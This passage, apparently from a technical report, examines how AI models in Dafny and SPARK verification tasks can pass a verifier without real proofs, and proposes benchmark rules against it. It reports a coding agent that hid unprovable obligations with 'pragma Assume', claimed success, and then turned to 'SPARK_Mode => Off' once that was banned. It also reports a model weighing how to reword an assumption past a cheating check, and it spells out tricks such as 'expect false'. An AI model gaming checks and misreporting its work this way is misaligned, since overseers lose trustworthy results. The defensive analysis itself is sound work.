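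A failed `expect` would have stopped the Python program with an error, not a time or memory limit, so the results contain no sign of a failing check. They don't rule one out, because a program that runs out of time may never reach the check that would have failed. There are no such test results for the 14 verified solutions to hard problems or for the 725 DafnyBench programs.

### A penalty that outweighs the verifier

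*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models with a reward in which the check for cheating overrides the verifier. An answer scores from 0 to 1 for the share of proof obligations it meets. Full verification without cheating adds 2, altering the specification subtracts 1, and using a forbidden construct subtracts 3.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
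| verifies, with no cheating detected | 2 to 3 |
| honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| verifies only after altering the specification | −1 to 0 |
| no answer at all | −1.5 |
| uses a forbidden construct | −2 or less |

In a task where the model wrote both code and proof, this training raised the largest model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench programs it had not seen in training.

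Ma and colleagues forbid unchecked assumptions, axioms and other unproved claims, and directives that exclude code from verification. It is unclear whether this list includes checked assumptions such as `expect`. The body `expect false` meets every proof obligation, so it would score 3 if `expect` is allowed and at most −2 if it is forbidden.

The researchers acknowledge that this kind of check can catch only what is on its list. In one of their training episodes, for example, the model worked out that the contract was impossible to satisfy. It then added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation was proved. The check for cheating caught the assumption and imposed the penalty. In its next turn, the model wrote about whether a differently phrased assumption would get past the check.

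By the end of training, almost none of the largest model's DafnyBench answers failed the check. But the check covers only the constructs on the list, so it would miss any other way around the proof that the model might have found.

None of the five published lists names `expect`:

| Study | What the model writes | Forbidden in Dafny |
|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | proof steps | `assume false`, `{:verify false}` |
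| Bursuc and colleagues | code and proof | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, other shortcuts |
| Tan | code and proof | `assume false`, other unproved `assume` statements, `{:verify false}` |
| Breen and colleagues | proof steps, or code and proof | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}` |
| Ma and colleagues | proof steps, or code and proof | unchecked assumptions, axioms, excluded code |

The programs that enforce these rules may be stricter than the published descriptions.

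### A coding agent that used pragma Assume

The closest documented case involves SPARK. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI coding agents, which edit files and run tools on their own, wrote and verified security software. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations across all of the software. A human supervisor directed and reviewed the work but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

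One of the programs implements ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. In the first version, the agent could not prove some of the obligations, so it suppressed them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. Philipp describes this as one incident and doesn't say how many assumptions there were or how often agents behaved this way.

A SPARK program checks a `pragma Assume` only if it was built with assertions enabled. Philipp does not say whether they were, so these assumptions may have been checked or unchecked. Either way, the agent reported a proof it did not have.

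A human reviewer caught the problem. The instructions the agent loads before starting work now forbid using `pragma Assume` to hide weak code or contracts. This stopped the misuse, but the agent then began excluding code from proof in many places with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Philipp decided against automatically banning this setting because some code, such as network connection handling, has to stay outside the proof. The project relies on the written instructions and human review instead.

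Tests also found mistakes that the proofs had missed. In another encryption program, FrodoKEM, one routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the standard. GNATprove had proved that the routine would run without errors, but not that it followed the standard. Tests with published inputs and outputs for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

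### Whether models have used expect to pass verification

There appears to be no documented case of a model using Dafny's `expect` to get around a proof. None of these six studies reports one.

This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A filter that doesn't search for `expect` can't count it. Among the five Dafny studies, only Breen and colleagues report test results for the verified programs, and even a complete set of tests would not reveal checks that never fail, like those in `BinarySearch`. Researchers who have kept their models' answers could run a text search for cases and then read the matches.

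The evidence shows that the risk is realistic. The agent in Philipp's study used a similar statement when a proof was too hard, and the model in Ma and colleagues' study considered rewording an assumption after a penalty. Dafny's documentation recommends `expect` as an improvement on `assume`, so a model that has learned from it could also replace `assume` with `expect` without trying to deceive.

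### Banning expect in benchmarks and training

For benchmarks and training, the best rule is to ban new `expect` statements. The tasks are usually self-contained, so the model has no external results to check. If a condition is always true, the model can try to prove it with an `assert`, and the benchmark is supposed to measure its ability to write such proofs.

The ban should cover only statements that the model adds. Some programs may already contain an `expect` in a unit test, and a model should not lose marks for leaving it there. Ma and colleagues already handle other constructs this way. Their check removes comments and strings, compares the model's program with the original, and rejects only new uses. Removing comments would also prevent false alarms when a comment contains the word "expect".

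The filter must also reject unchecked assumptions. If it rejected `expect` but accepted `assume {:axiom}`, a model could improve its score by replacing a runtime-checked condition with an unchecked one. The agent that switched from `pragma Assume` to `SPARK_Mode => Off` shows that banning one construct can lead an agent to use another.

### Allowing expect in tests and after external calls

A complete ban is harder to justify for software that people will use. Unit tests and wrappers like `Random'` rely on `expect`. A wrapper can return a failure value instead, but then every caller has to handle it. If a model is forbidden to use `expect` and doesn't write the code to handle failures, it may declare that the external method satisfies its postcondition, which is less safe.

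A narrower rule would allow `expect` in methods marked `{:test}` and directly after calls to external methods, as long as the condition involves only the external result and fixed values. This gives a model little opportunity to avoid a proof. Let r be the external result, C(r) the condition of the check and Q a later goal that does not involve r. If the external method has no postcondition, the verifier must prove

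for all r: (C(r) ⇒ Q)

This is equivalent to

(C(r) is true for at least one r) ⇒ Q

If at least one value of r can pass the check, the verifier still has to prove Q in full. Suppose `Sort` calls `Random(6)` and then runs `expect r < 6`. The check doesn't help prove that the output is in order. The check `expect r < 6 && 6 < r` would make the proof succeed, because no number passes it. An `assert false` probe after the check would expose this trick.

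The rule must strictly limit which other variables the condition can mention. If the condition could mention the output `b`, a model could add "and `b` is sorted" to a check on a random number. If it mentions the method's inputs, as `expect 0 <= r < n` does in `Random'`, then for every permitted input, at least one value of `r` must pass. A person should also approve the list of external methods, because a model that can declare new ones can give them false postconditions.

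Some methods also need to check their inputs because unverified code calls them. *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code* proposes a `recommends` clause for such checks. It resembles a precondition but moves some of the responsibility from the caller to the called method. The paper presents a prototype for Java in OpenJML and discusses an extension to Dafny. If the clause were part of a method's header, a tool that compares contracts could detect any new input check that a model declared there.

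### Running every verified program

The remaining option is to accept `expect` anywhere but run each program after it verifies. The table compares this with the two rules:

| Use of `expect` | Complete ban | Only in tests and after external calls | Running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `expect false` as the body of `Sort` | rejects it | rejects it | halts on the first run |
| `Root` with the mistyped loop condition and a late check | rejects it | rejects it | usually misses the mistake |
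| `BinarySearch` with checks instead of invariants | rejects it | rejects it | finds no wrong answer |
| the check in the unit test `TestSpread` | rejects it | accepts it | passes |
| the check in the wrapper `Random'` | rejects it | accepts it | passes if the generator works |

Running the program is the only one of the three methods that doesn't depend on a list of statements, so it would catch a program that always halts for a reason nobody thought to forbid. It can also reveal weak specifications, as it did for FrodoKEM. But it doesn't show whether the model wrote a proof or replaced it with a check that happens to pass, so a benchmark that measures proof writing needs the ban even if it runs every program.

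The tests should also record why a program stopped. If Breen and colleagues had counted every program that failed a test as incorrect, they would have rejected 89 programs for which they report no wrong answer. A benchmark can look for failing checks by starting with small inputs and a generous time limit, and by treating a halt differently from a timeout. Software that people will use benefits from both the narrower rule and the test runs, because the rule protects the proof and the runs can expose external code that keeps failing its checks.
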